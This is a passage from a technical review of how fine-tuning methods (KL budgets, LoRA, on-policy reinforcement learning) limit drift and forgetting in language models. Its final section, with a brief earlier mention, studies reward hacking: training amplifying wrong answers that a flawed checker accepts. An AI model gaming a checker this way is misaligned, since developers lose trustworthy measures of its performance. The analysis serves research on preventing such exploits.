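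Measuring KL divergence requires no test questions and can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for, but it doesn't show whether those changes are good or bad. Whether the stopping rule uses the size of the divergence or its growth also matters. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) abandons a run if the KL divergence grows by more than a set proportion for several steps in a row, or if the training reward drops sharply. This catches sudden instability but allows steady drift. With a threshold of 10%, a divergence growing by 9% per step would never trigger the rule, yet it would be about 5,500 times larger after 100 steps.

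### KL budgets

A KL budget is a limit on the reverse KL from the initial model. The developer measures this divergence during training and stops before it exceeds the limit. The event bound and Pinsker's inequality depend only on the divergence, so on the prompts measured they apply equally to a stopped model and a penalised one with the same divergence. A developer can set a budget of 0.1 nats for any reward, whereas a penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ and rewards between 0 and 1 guarantees only that the divergence at the optimum is at most 10 nats. The ratio cap does not apply to a model stopped on a budget, because it holds only for the penalty's optimal policy.

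The size of a suitable budget depends on what it is for. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much divergence is useful when a reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons. In their simplified model, true rewards vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The gain in true reward from a budget of $K$ nats is then at most

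$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Raising $K$ above the logarithm does not raise this limit, and it risks over-optimisation. With 300,000 comparisons and $p$ at 1%, the useful budget is about 8.7 nats, and ten times as much data would add only 2.3. In their experiments, the highest true reward grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well. They selected or reweighted responses from the initial model and did not train a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually uses more divergence for the same improvement, so the figure does not transfer directly to it.

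A budget chosen to maximise reward may be far too large for safety. If a response to a given prompt starts with a probability of one in a million, keeping it below 1% requires a budget of about 0.08 nats, less than a hundredth of 8.7 nats. Gao and colleagues also note that a very small, well-targeted change can substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget.

The guarantee also depends on measuring the divergence accurately, and an average over samples can miss a rare response. A response that the trained model gives 1% of the time can add several nats if the initial model would almost never give it, but a sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of missing it. Checks also need to be frequent. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so it would rise by about 21% between steps 100 and 110.

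A KL budget therefore still requires the reference policy, but only for measurement, not in the loss. The frozen copy has to score fresh samples from the model in training only at each check, so the developer can unload it in between. To avoid keeping the copy, a developer could generate responses from the initial model once, store them with their log-probabilities, and use them to track the forward KL instead. Forward KL is good at detecting the loss of old behaviours but worse at detecting new ones.

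## Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the form of the weight change, while small learning rates and early stopping limit its size. Developers use LoRA mainly to save memory, but it also has a reputation for reducing forgetting.

LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only an addition to it, a scaled product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and the scale $\alpha$ is a constant. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, and the rank of $BA$ is at most $r$. With $r=16$, adapting a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix requires about 131,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the initial model.

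The original weights never change, so a developer can recover the initial model by switching the adapter off. Measuring the KL divergence then takes extra computation but no second copy of the model.

### Rank limits directions, not size

A small example shows what the rank restricts. Suppose a matrix turns a two-number representation of the text, $(h_1, h_2)$, into scores for two possible next tokens, and LoRA adds this change to it:

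$$\begin{pmatrix} c \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} c & c \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The change has rank 1 for any nonzero $c$. It adds $c(h_1+h_2)$ to the first token's score and nothing to the second's. The low rank protects only text for which $h_1+h_2=0$, where the scores stay the same. On other text, the effect can be made arbitrarily large by the choice of $c$. If $h_1+h_2=1$ and the first token starts with a probability of one in a million, setting $c$ to 14 raises that probability to about 55%.

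Rank alone does not limit how far a fine-tuned model can diverge from its starting point. A rank-16 change to a matrix with 4,096-dimensional input has no effect along 4,080 independent input directions, but representations of real text usually have some component along the other 16. Conversely, tiny random changes to every weight have full rank but may hardly alter the model.

A low learning rate would still limit the size of an adapter, but LoRA usually uses a high one. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights.

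### Code and mathematics

LoRA's reputation for limiting forgetting rests largely on *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), in which Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics. They used either continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text or instruction tuning on at most about 100 million tokens of questions and answers, repeated for up to 16 epochs. They tried ranks of 16, 64 and 256 and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. They measured retained ability by the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science.

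In the table, "new skill" is accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, or on GSM8K. Each score is the peak, except LoRA's 41.7, which is from the fourth epoch, so these scores may come from different checkpoints than the retained scores.

| Training | LoRA rank | New skill, LoRA | New skill, full | Retained, LoRA | Retained, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 256 | 22.4 | 26.3 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
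| Code, instruction tuning | 64 | 41.7 | 49.7 | 50.9 | 41.4 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 256 | 20.3 | 29.3 | 61.6 | 61.3 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 256 | 63.4 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 55.9 |

After code training, LoRA retained 7 to 10 points more than full fine-tuning, but it had also learned less. In continued pretraining on code, its best score roughly matched what full fine-tuning had reached after a fifth of the data. As with the supervised anchors, the useful comparison is between models that have learned the same amount.

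Biderman and colleagues made that comparison by plotting retained ability against performance on the new skill for every length of training. LoRA still had the better trade-off for code. In instruction tuning, LoRA with a rank of 256 matched full fine-tuning's best HumanEval score and forgot less. It had no such advantage for mathematics. In continued pretraining, the two curves roughly overlapped at first, but full fine-tuning went on to reach much higher scores without forgetting more. In instruction tuning, full fine-tuning had the slightly better trade-off.

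When trained on the code instructions, models with weight decay or attention dropout, two ordinary regularisers, learned and forgot about as much as models with full fine-tuning alone. LoRA at rank 256 learned as much and forgot less. When each model wrote 50 solutions to a programming problem, LoRA's solutions were more varied than those from full fine-tuning but less varied than the initial model's.

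### Comparisons across learning rates

Biderman and colleagues compared each method at the learning rate where it learned best. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, included every learning rate in their sweep and checkpoints from the middle of each run to see which combinations of learning and forgetting each method could reach. On GPT-2 small, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Higher ranks generally gave LoRA a better trade-off, the opposite of what one would expect if low rank were what protected against forgetting.

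They found the same advantage for full fine-tuning when they trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics. When they kept only the best learning rate for each method, the earlier pattern returned. Full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less if it uses a lower learning rate.

The result holds only for full fine-tuning with the optimizer used in pretraining. Models fine-tuned with other optimizers forgot more for the same amount learned. The 7-billion-parameter test used only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had also found full fine-tuning better, so it is not evidence against LoRA's advantage on code at that size.

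Newer models still lose less general ability with LoRA than with full fine-tuning when developers choose settings by performance on the new task, as many do. In the new-facts experiment by Prashant and colleagues, Qwen3-4B lost 7.4 points on the general tests with LoRA and 9.6 with full fine-tuning, although accuracy on the new task was similar (82.3% and 83.5%). Llama-3-8B lost 5.3 points with LoRA and 9.0 with full fine-tuning, again at similar task accuracy.

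These averages hide large differences between abilities. On Qwen3-4B, LoRA reduced the drop in MMLU score from 19.6 points to 9.2, but increased the drop on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, from 2.0 to 6.9. The penalty on distance from the initial weights led to less forgetting than LoRA on Qwen3-4B, but slightly more on Llama-3-8B.

The learning rate can also undo LoRA's advantage over other adapters. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six adapter methods in twelve settings, choosing each learning rate by performance on the new task. LoRA forgot the least in nine settings. In one of the other three, its selected learning rate was unusually high, and it forgot the most.

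### What the adapter leaves frozen

Part of LoRA's protection may come from the matrices it leaves frozen. Developers usually attach adapters to the attention and feedforward layers and freeze the output embeddings, the vectors that turn the model's final representation into a score for each token. Han, Song and Park (2026) found in *A Deafening Silence* that much of the forgetting in full training can come from these vectors.

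At every step, training lowers the score of each token that is not the correct next one, so it only ever lowers the scores of tokens that never appear in the new data. The gradients for these tokens are tiny, but they all point the same way, and Adam scales them up into full-sized steps. When Han and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on Korean text, freezing the output-embedding entries with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% in five of six models, without harming what the models learned.

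Training the output embeddings alongside a LoRA adapter, without changing the adapter's rank, increased forgetting 23-fold in one model and 16-fold in another. Comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning therefore mix two differences, the rank of the change and which matrices can change.

This might help explain why LoRA protected against forgetting more after training on code than after training on mathematics. For one model family, Han and colleagues found that tokens rare in the new data made up 34% of the old text for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and forgetting rose in the same order. Without LoRA, training on code would then damage the output embeddings more than training on mathematics would, and LoRA prevents this damage by keeping those embeddings frozen. Nobody has tested this explanation on Llama-2-7B, and the output embeddings mattered much less when Han and colleagues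 trained on English instructions.

### Large new directions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, examined the changed weights. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a pair of directions (its singular vectors) and a size (its singular value). Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the largest pieces of the original matrix, while LoRA added large pieces whose directions resembled none of the original ones. The paper calls these added pieces intruder dimensions. In Llama-2-7B, they appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256 but were absent at rank 2,048.

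To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank only the largest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, shrinking these to 30% of their size reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.1%. Enlarging them increased forgetting, and so did shrinking original directions of similar size. Much of the forgetting therefore came from the size of a few directions, which a rank limit does not restrict.

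The learning rate and $\alpha$ both affected how many intruders appeared. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small model that classifies text, at several learning rates. LoRA generally forgot less than full fine-tuning at equal accuracy on the new task, but at high learning rates it developed many intruders and forgot more. Keeping $\alpha$ at 8 instead of raising it with the rank also produced more intruders and more forgetting, without changing accuracy.

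Evidence is mixed on whether lower ranks reduce forgetting when a model is trained on several tasks in a row. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Intruders accumulated, LoRA lost earlier abilities faster than full fine-tuning, and the lowest ranks lost them fastest. Soutif-Cormerais, Magistri and colleagues also merged adapters between tasks, but they used an image classifier and found that lower ranks forgot less (*An Empirical Analysis of Forgetting in Pre-trained Models with Incremental Low-Rank Updates*, 2024).

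*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the largest benefit. BERT, another text classifier, lost an average of 0.6 points of accuracy on earlier tasks with LoRA and 19.9 with full fine-tuning. But the fully fine-tuned model finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. Adding the lost points back suggests that it reached about 79% when it first learned the tasks and the LoRA model only about 60%, so the LoRA model had much less accuracy to lose.

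### Reinforcement learning without the penalty

If LoRA kept a policy close enough to its starting point, developers could drop the KL penalty from reinforcement learning. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, offer a theorem and some experiments in support. The theorem concerns a one-layer network trained for $t$ steps of plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, with gradients no larger than $G$. Apart from a small error term, it states that with high probability

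$$\mathrm{KL} \;\lesssim\; M e^{M}, \qquad M = C\,\big(2\sqrt r+\sqrt d+\sqrt k\big)^2, \qquad C = \eta\sqrt k\,G\,t\,\big(1+\eta\sqrt k\,G\big)^t$$

The bound exists only because $\eta$, $t$ and $G$ limit the size of the change. It grows with the rank, but only slightly. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, going from rank 16 to rank 128 raises $M$ by about 23%. With $G=1$ and the learning rate and number of steps from Rottman and colleagues' experiments, $M$ is about 2,000 at rank 16, so the bound is vacuous. They present it as a heuristic, not as a guarantee for real language models.

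Their experiments are more informative. They trained three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K with GRPO, using ranks from 4 to 128. The KL divergence from the initial model rose with rank and was about ten times higher at ranks of 64 and above than at 16 and below. Removing the KL penalty made little difference to accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science.

On Gemma-3-1B, a rank-16 adapter's divergence was about a tenth of full fine-tuning's, whether or not the loss included a penalty. Without the penalty, full fine-tuning's reward collapsed to zero, while the adapter's stayed just below 4. Full fine-tuning with the penalty reached 3, so the adapter's low divergence was not merely the result of failing to learn.

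But every run used the same learning rate, $5\times10^{-6}$. The best rate for full fine-tuning is usually about a tenth of the best rate for LoRA, so this one may have been too high for full fine-tuning. A lower rate might have prevented the collapse without a penalty or an adapter. The runs also lasted only 300 steps and used one random seed.

Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate for each method and found that reinforcement learning on math worked as well with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, even at rank 1. They attribute this to how little information such training conveys, roughly one bit per response. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 responses to each provides about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters.

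They did not measure forgetting, but their argument is a reason to doubt that low rank keeps a model close to its starting point. An adapter with enough capacity to learn everything a good reward can teach can also learn unwanted behavior, such as fooling the grader, from a flawed reward. Researchers have also changed a model's character with rank-one adapters.

### Limiting the size of the change

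LoRA limits the rank of the weight change but not its size, and several methods add a limit on size. *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2025) constructs the adapter so that none of its singular values can exceed a chosen limit, and reports that this avoids forgetting in vision models with little loss of performance on the new task.

*Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) tested such a bound on a language model. The bound made the change to the weights smaller but spread it over more directions. The change's effective rank, which counts directions according to how evenly the change uses them, rose from 341 to 504. The model also predicted Wikipedia text better than one trained with standard LoRA, though training was somewhat unstable. This suggests that low rank is not what protects old knowledge,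 since the wider spread should then have made forgetting worse.

A uniform limit restricts all directions equally, although some matter much more to old abilities than others. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) introduced LaLoRA, which works in two stages.

1. **Estimate how much each adapter weight matters.** Before training, the developer runs the model on a few examples of abilities worth keeping. For each adapter weight $\theta_i$, the squared gradient of the correct answer's log-probability gives an importance $F_i$. This approximates the curvature of the loss on old abilities, which is how sharply that loss would rise if the weight moved.

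2. **Charge for moving the important ones.** Training on the new task then adds the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{i,0})^2$$

where $\theta_{i,0}$ is the weight's starting value and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

Since $B$ starts at zero, small changes to $A$ initially have no effect, so the gradient with respect to $A$ is zero. By this formula, the penalty then applies only to $B$.

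The penalty is closely related to KL divergence. If the initial model had written the example answers, the penalty would be roughly proportional, for small changes, to the forward KL on those examples. LaLoRA is thus effectively an explicit penalty, although training requires only the stored starting values and importances, not a reference policy.

Sliwa and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, using rank 16 in every run. They measured retained ability with the same three tests that Biderman and colleagues used. The plain penalty in the table is the same formula with every $F_i$ equal.

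| Method | Retained ability | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| LoRA with plain penalty, weaker | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| LoRA with plain penalty, stronger | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| LaLoRA, weaker | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| LaLoRA, stronger | 64.9 | 24.0 |

At the same rank, LaLoRA kept up to 4 points more of the old abilities than plain LoRA, and its 0.8-point loss on GSM8K was smaller than the variation between random seeds. Plain LoRA had therefore forgotten more than learning the task required, and the rank limit did not prevent this. Even the plain penalty, which uses no information about old abilities, recovered 2.4 points with no loss on the new task. The curvature weights helped most at higher penalty strengths, where the plain penalty began to block learning.

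The main comparison includes no run of plain LoRA at a lower learning rate, which might have achieved part of the same reduction in forgetting. The examples used to compute the importances also came from the three datasets used to measure retention. Importances computed from WinoGrande or ARC alone still reduced forgetting on all three, so the protection extends somewhat beyond the chosen examples. But all three are multiple-choice tests of common sense and science, and the results don't show whether the penalty would preserve honesty or a tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

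## Learning from the model's own samples

Low-rank adapters and small learning rates restrict how training changes the weights. Reinforcement learning can also keep a model close to its starting point because it trains on responses the model has just generated. This on-policy data may explain how a run with no KL term can leave the model's other abilities largely intact.

For a single prompt, policy-gradient methods such as GRPO follow the gradient

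$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

where $A(y)$ is again the advantage, positive for better-than-expected responses. Supervised fine-tuning follows a similar gradient, but its responses come from a fixed dataset and $A$ is always 1.

Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples, so responses the model rarely writes have little influence. If a response has a probability of one in a million, a run that draws 320,000 samples has a 73% chance of never producing it. On-policy training also weakens as the model improves. Once every response is correct, the expected update is zero, because the model cannot make all its responses more likely at once. A supervised loss on a fixed set of responses, however, keeps raising their probability.

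### The nearest fully correct policy

Suppose a checker marks each response to a prompt right or wrong. Let $S$ be the set of correct responses and $s$ the initial model's success rate. Sampling from the initial model and discarding the wrong responses gives the distribution

$$q^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{s} \;\text{ for } y \text{ in } S, \qquad q^*(y) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that no other fully correct policy is as close to the initial model in reverse KL. A fully correct policy $q$ puts all its probability on $S$, where $\pi_0(y) = s\,q^*(y)$. Hence

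$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_{y\in S} q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{s\,q^*(y)} = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*) + \log\frac{1}{s}$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, and the term before it is zero only when $q = q^*$.

A model that succeeds with probability $s$ must therefore diverge by at least $\log(1/s)$ nats from its starting point to become fully correct. This is 1.39 nats if the model already succeeds 25% of the time and 6.9 nats if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Filtering also limits rare responses more tightly than the divergence alone does. At 6.9 nats, the event bound would allow a one-in-a-million response to reach a probability of 55%, but filtering makes no response more than a thousand times as likely, so this one can reach at most 0.1%.

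Supervised data can be as correct as the model's own successful samples but much farther from what the initial model would write. If the dataset always gives a correct answer that the initial model would write once in a million attempts, a model that learns to imitate it ends up with a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the initial model, regardless of how often the initial model already succeeded.

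### A convergence theorem and its premises

Shenfeld and colleagues go on to argue that policy gradient finds the nearest solution without any penalty. They treat training as two alternating steps. The model filters its current responses, and then it moves to the policy that best fits the filtered responses among those it can represent. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the model can represent and $P^*$ the set of fully correct ones. Their theorem states that, for a binary reward, a convex $\Pi$ and "suitable regularity conditions", training converges to

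$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi\in P^*\cap\,\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The binary reward is a large part of why the model stays close to its starting point. A learned reward model gives graded scores, and if one response scores higher than all others, the only policy with the highest average reward always gives that response. If the response is 200 tokens long and has an average log-probability of −1 per token under the initial model, that policy is 200 nats from the initial model. Maximising a graded reward therefore offers no comparable protection against drift without a penalty or early stopping.

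The proof places a narrower condition on $\Pi$ than the theorem does. It assumes that $\Pi$ is an exponential family, in which averaging the log-probabilities of two policies and rescaling gives another policy in the family. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally have this property. The proof also assumes that every policy in $\Pi$ gives every response some probability, and that $\Pi$ contains a fully correct policy. These two assumptions contradict each other unless every possible response is correct. The obvious repair is to treat the fully correct policy as a limit that training approaches but never reaches.

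The proof also requires the model to refit the filtered responses completely in each round, or with errors that add up to a finite total. Real policy gradient takes a small step and then draws new samples, which can lead somewhere else. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, examine the simplest case, a single prompt with a separate adjustable score for each response. With very small steps, the ratio between two correct responses changes at the rate

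$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-V)$$

where $V$ is the current success rate. The likelier response pulls ahead, whereas filtering would keep the ratio fixed.

Suppose responses A and B are correct and start at 20% and 10%, while C is wrong and starts at 70%. Filtering keeps A twice as likely as B. When policy gradient reaches 99% accuracy, A is about 14 times as likely as B, and the model is 1.35 nats from its starting point, compared with 1.14 for the nearest equally accurate policy. A's share approaches 100% if training continues. Policy gradient narrowly misses the nearest solution here, so the theorem is better read as an explanation of a tendency than as a guarantee.

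### Forgetting without a KL term

The experiments support that tendency. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls robots, to pick up a can in a simulator. The reinforcement learning runs used a binary reward and a KL coefficient of zero. For the supervised runs, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones. For each method, the researchers trained models with many settings and compared the best trade-offs between performing well on the new task and keeping old abilities.

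The language models' scores on six general tests hardly changed as they learned a new task through reinforcement learning, but fell when they learned it through supervised training. The fall was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss on the general tests. Supervised models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off on chemistry.

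The supervised runs used learning rates of $10^{-5}$ to $9\times10^{-5}$, well above the $10^{-6}$ that Lin and colleagues found much safer, so lower rates might have narrowed the gap. But the reinforcement learning runs used rates of $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$, so a small learning rate does not explain why those models forgot so little.

### What predicts forgetting

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough for hundreds of runs per method. They first trained a three-layer network to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only on the digits, accepting any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Many policies can solve this task perfectly, as with most tasks for language models.

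The table shows how well each measure of change predicted forgetting in this toy task. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a fitted quadratic curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
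| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |

The KL divergences use only digit images, yet they predict how much performance the model loses on clothing images. The KL formula doesn't guarantee this for prompts outside the training set, so the result is useful evidence that staying close to the starting model on the new task can protect old abilities. It supports an explicit KL penalty as much as it supports on-policy data. The two directions of KL predicted the losses almost equally well, so the result is a weak reason to prefer either one.

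Weight changes were much poorer predictors, even when Shenfeld and colleagues weighted them by importance, as LaLoRA's penalty does. All the methods produced full-rank changes. Shenfeld and colleagues traced to rounding the sparse updates in earlier work, which had suggested that reinforcement learning alters only a small part of a network. The bfloat16 format keeps so few digits that adding $10^{-5}$ to a weight of 0.02 leaves it unchanged. With a more precise format, the models performed the same and the updates were no longer sparse.

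In the language models, the $R^2$ for forward KL was 0.71. Lambert cites the 0.96 figure without mentioning that it comes from the toy task.

A correlation does not show that KL divergence causes forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the training data directly. In the toy task, they calculated the filtered distribution for each image and used supervised training on labels drawn from it, which caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. Forgetting therefore depended on the solution the data led to rather than on the training algorithm.

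### SimPO on other models' answers

Two differences from supervised training could explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. It uses the model's own samples, and it usually makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to separate the effects of these differences.

| Method | Whose responses | Pushes down wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
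| GRPO | The current model's | Yes |
| Reinforcing correct answers only | The current model's | No |
| SimPO | Other models' | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Another model's | No |

The two methods that used the current model's responses both led to little forgetting and a small KL divergence. SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning, so the form of its loss alone does not explain why Meng and colleagues' models stayed close to their starting points.

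The SimPO loss in this comparison used total log-probabilities, where Meng and colleagues had used averages, and the learning rates were at least ten times their highest. The comparison therefore showed what the loss does without the small learning rate they had credited with keeping the model close to its starting point.

### A second test of the KL explanation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) independently compared the two kinds of training in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle solved by writing an equation that reaches a target number. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the supervised data. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks plus a mathematics test and two safety tests. The table gives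 changes in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
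| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the trade-off between learning and forgetting stayed about the same in every setting except Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot about as little in most settings. On these tasks, then, most of the reduction in forgetting usually credited to the penalty came from training on the model's own samples.

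Chen and colleagues' results fit less well with the idea that KL divergence determines forgetting. Across all their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was only 0.52. The square of this correlation, about 0.27, is the closer counterpart to Shenfeld and colleagues' 0.71. Even these figures are not fully comparable, because a quadratic curve can fit data better than a straight line, and Chen and colleagues pooled tasks with enormously different divergences.

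Forward KL may rank training runs on one task reasonably well, but a developer cannot assume that a divergence that was safe on one task will be safe on another. Llama-3.2-1B moved 70.6 nats on Countdown under GRPO and lost nothing on other tasks, while Qwen2.5-1.5B moved only 3.0 nats on MMLU when it trained on its own correct answers, and lost 14 points. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from just 100 examples, but noise is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

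### Why samples from the initial model are not enough

The 14-point loss is also surprising because the run trained only on the initial model's own correct responses. These are a sample from the fully correct distribution nearest the initial model, so by the filtering argument, they should change the model least of any available data. But across their experiments, Chen and colleagues found that such training caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning for a similar gain.

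A finite sample only approximates the distribution it came from. Chen and colleagues kept at most five responses per prompt and trained on them for two epochs, using a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ for the small models. This training could raise the probabilities of those responses well above their probabilities in the filtered distribution. With fresh samples, training stops pushing the probabilities up once the answers are correct. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, supervised training on the fixed samples caused less forgetting, but the model did not learn the task as well, even after ten epochs.

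Generating new responses at the start of each epoch was enough to remove most of the forgetting, and accuracy on the new task matched or exceeded that of ordinary supervised training. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit without sampling at every step. The result is also relevant to SimPO, where Meng and colleagues' Llama-3-Instruct model lost 18 points on GSM8K after training on responses the initial model had generated once, before training began.

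Chen and colleagues explain the advantage of fresh samples with a simulation of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model is a single curve, reinforcement learning forgets slightly more than supervised training. When the model also has two curves, reinforcement learning can move one towards the new task and leave the other in place. The comparison is somewhat uneven because supervised training used a learning rate 15 times as high as reinforcement learning did, and failed to learn the task at the lower rate. Reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was farther from anything the model already produced.

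### When the nearest solution is an exploit

Everything so far assumes that the checker accepts only good answers. Suppose a model solves a prompt 1% of the time, and 4% of the time gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts. Filtering produces a policy that exploits the checker 80% of the time and has a KL divergence of 3.0 nats from the initial model. The nearest policy that is always correct is 4.6 nats away. Staying close to the initial model therefore favours the exploit, because the model already produced it more often than the correct answer.

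Even with an explicit KL penalty, the exploit remains four times as common as the correct answer at any value of $\beta$, because the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every response with the same reward by the same factor. Li and colleagues use this known result as a baseline in which ideal training changes how often the model gives accepted answers to each prompt, but not their relative frequencies.

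Real training differs from the baseline partly because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. If a wrong answer earns a reward on one prompt, the update may also make that answer more likely on others. On prompts where the answer is marked wrong, updates make it less likely, and this effect also spreads. Whether an exploit becomes more common can therefore depend on how many prompts it earns a reward on.

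Li and colleagues tested this with a 101,706-parameter transformer that multiplied single digits. With 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, they could calculate every probability exactly. The checker accepted the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer on each prompt. They varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer, without changing the checker's overall error rate. Initially, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong, averaged over prompts. The table shows the change in that share, in percentage points.

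| Training method | Different wrong answer on each prompt | Same wrong answer on all 64 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients with Adam, rate $10^{-3}$ | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Exact gradients with Adam, rate $3\times10^{-3}$ | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO with sampled answers | −10.3 | +66.3 |

Training nearly eliminated the isolated exploits, but it often amplified the shared one. The increase of 2.8 points is within its margin of error, so the learning rate also matters. With plain gradient descent, the shared exploit took over completely and true accuracy fell to zero. When Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the network, the number of prompts that shared a wrong answer no longer mattered.

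A rough rule predicts when shared weights favour an exploit, a wrong answer that some prompts accept. The rule sums the model's probability of giving that answer across all prompts, then takes the share of this total that falls on prompts that accept it. Shared weights tend to make the answer more likely if this share exceeds the model's current pass rate, and less likely otherwise. For a wrong answer that 16 of the 64 prompts accepted, the share was initially 68% and the pass rate about 48%, so the answer could become more likely at first and less likely once the pass rate exceeded 68%. The rule omits other effects of about the same size, so at best it predicts the direction of the change.

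A KL penalty pulled the model back towards its original mix of accepted answers, whether that helped or hurt. When each prompt had a different exploit, a coefficient of 0.3 undid the helpful suppression and lowered true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The choice of which checker errors to fix also mattered. Li and colleagues found that removing one shared exploit left true accuracy higher than removing the same number of isolated ones, by 8 points at the lower learning rate and 38 points at the higher one. They planted the exploits in a very small model, and they offer the mechanism only as a hypothesis about language models.

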